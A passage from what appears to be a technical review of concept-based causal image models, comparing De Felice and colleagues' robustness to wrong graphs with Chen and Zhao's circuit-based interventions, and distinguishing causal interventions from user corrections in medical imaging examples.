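A wrong graph lowers accuracy only slightly. De Felice and colleagues randomly reversed, added or removed edges and retrained the model. Accuracy on the lung-disease network was 71.8% with 5% of the edges altered and 70.2% with all of them altered. For car insurance it was 67.2% in both cases. They also prove that the model can approximate any function from the input to the target whatever its graph, because the weights can adapt to each image.

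De Felice and colleagues present this as robustness, and for prediction it is. For a causal explanation it is closer to a warning, because good accuracy gives the hospital almost no reason to believe that the graph is right. A model with the arrow between narrowing and spurs reversed would match the same data perfectly, but its answers to interventions would be wrong:

| Intervention | True answer | Answer with the arrow reversed |
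|---|---|---|
| Spurs = 1: probability of narrowing | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Narrowing = 1: probability of spurs | 0.9 | 0.6 |

With the reversed arrow, the hospital would conclude that preventing spurs prevents narrowing, and that treating narrowing does nothing for spurs.

Even with a correct graph, the predicted effect of changing a concept is uncertain, because the weights depend on the image. For an x-ray that shows narrowing, training only tests the product of the weight and the value for "narrowing present". When a user switches narrowing off, the model applies the same weight to a value that never accompanied that image in training. De Felice and colleagues do not claim to recover the true equations, but they consider their approximation sufficient for reliable interventions. This seems optimistic for changes that contradict the image.

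### A known graph and unreadable images

Chen and Zhao assume that the graph is known and that there are no unmeasured common causes. In their model, a neural network estimates each attribute from the image, and a probabilistic circuit (a network of sums and products) stores one probability table for each mechanism. The tables are estimated from the labels. To calculate the result of an intervention, the circuit leaves out the table for the attribute that the user set and keeps the others, as in the product formula for modularity.

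The difficult part is to combine the circuit with the image. If the attributes were the only causes of the image, and all of them affected it directly, the right formula would be

P(attributes | image, do) ∝ P(attributes | image) · P(attributes | do) / P(attributes)

Given the blurred x-ray, the probability is 0.45 for spurs with narrowing and 0.15 for spurs without it. When the user sets spurs to 1, the formula divides these by 0.9 and 0.3, the rates at which spurs occur with and without narrowing. Both results are 0.5, so the probability of narrowing returns to 0.5. The division removes exactly the evidence that spurs provide about narrowing. This is right for an intervention, but it discards useful evidence when the user is making a correction.

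Since the causes of an image are rarely known, Chen and Zhao use an approximation. They raise the network's probability to the power 1 − α and the circuit's to the power α, then multiply the two and rescale. Suppose a user sets narrowing to 1, and the network gives spurs a probability of 0.2 while the circuit gives 0.9. The combined probability is 0.42 with α = 0.3 and 0.86 with α = 0.9. A larger α gives the circuit more weight, which makes sense when the image is hard to read.

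In one dataset that Chen and Zhao used, each image contains two digits, and the second is one more than the first 80% of the time (with 0 following 9). On ordinary images, all the models performed similarly on most datasets. When the researchers turned the images upside down, accuracy on the digits fell from over 92% to under 20%. After a user supplied one digit, their model beat the next-best model by 23%. On upside-down photographs of celebrities, with two attributes supplied, the margin was 24%. The best α was 0.3 for ordinary images and between 0.7 and 0.9 for images that an attacker had altered.

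These gains are real, but they come from knowing how the attributes are correlated and do not show that a correction should count as a causal intervention. Chen and Zhao always set causes before their effects. In that order, with no unmeasured common causes, a correlation-based update of the circuit gives the same answer as a causal one. If the user says that the first digit is 4, both updates make 5 the probable second digit.

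Reversing the order would make the two methods give different results. Suppose the user says that the second digit is 5. The circuit's causal calculation leaves each of the ten possible first digits at 10%. A correlation-based update gives the first digit an 80% probability of being 4, which is right, because the user has only reported what the image shows. Chen and Zhao motivate their model by saying that knowing a patient smokes should raise the probability of lung cancer. By the same reasoning, knowing that a patient has lung cancer should raise the probability that they smoke, but a causal intervention on lung cancer would never raise it.

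Chen and Zhao did not test the model with a wrong graph. Their theory bounds the error by a weighted sum in which the circuit's error on the attributes has weight α, so a wrong graph could do the most harm on unreadable images, where α is large. If the arrow between narrowing and spurs were reversed, the circuit would leave spurs at 0.6 after a user set narrowing to 1, and with α = 0.9 the image would do little to offset the mistake.

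The circuit can calculate both kinds of update, so a hospital can use each where it fits. A radiologist who enters "this patient has spurs" needs the correlation-based update. A surgeon who wants to know what would happen if the spurs were gone needs the causal one, and a good reason to trust the arrows. The entered value alone doesn't determine which update is needed, so the software has to prompt the user to specify it.
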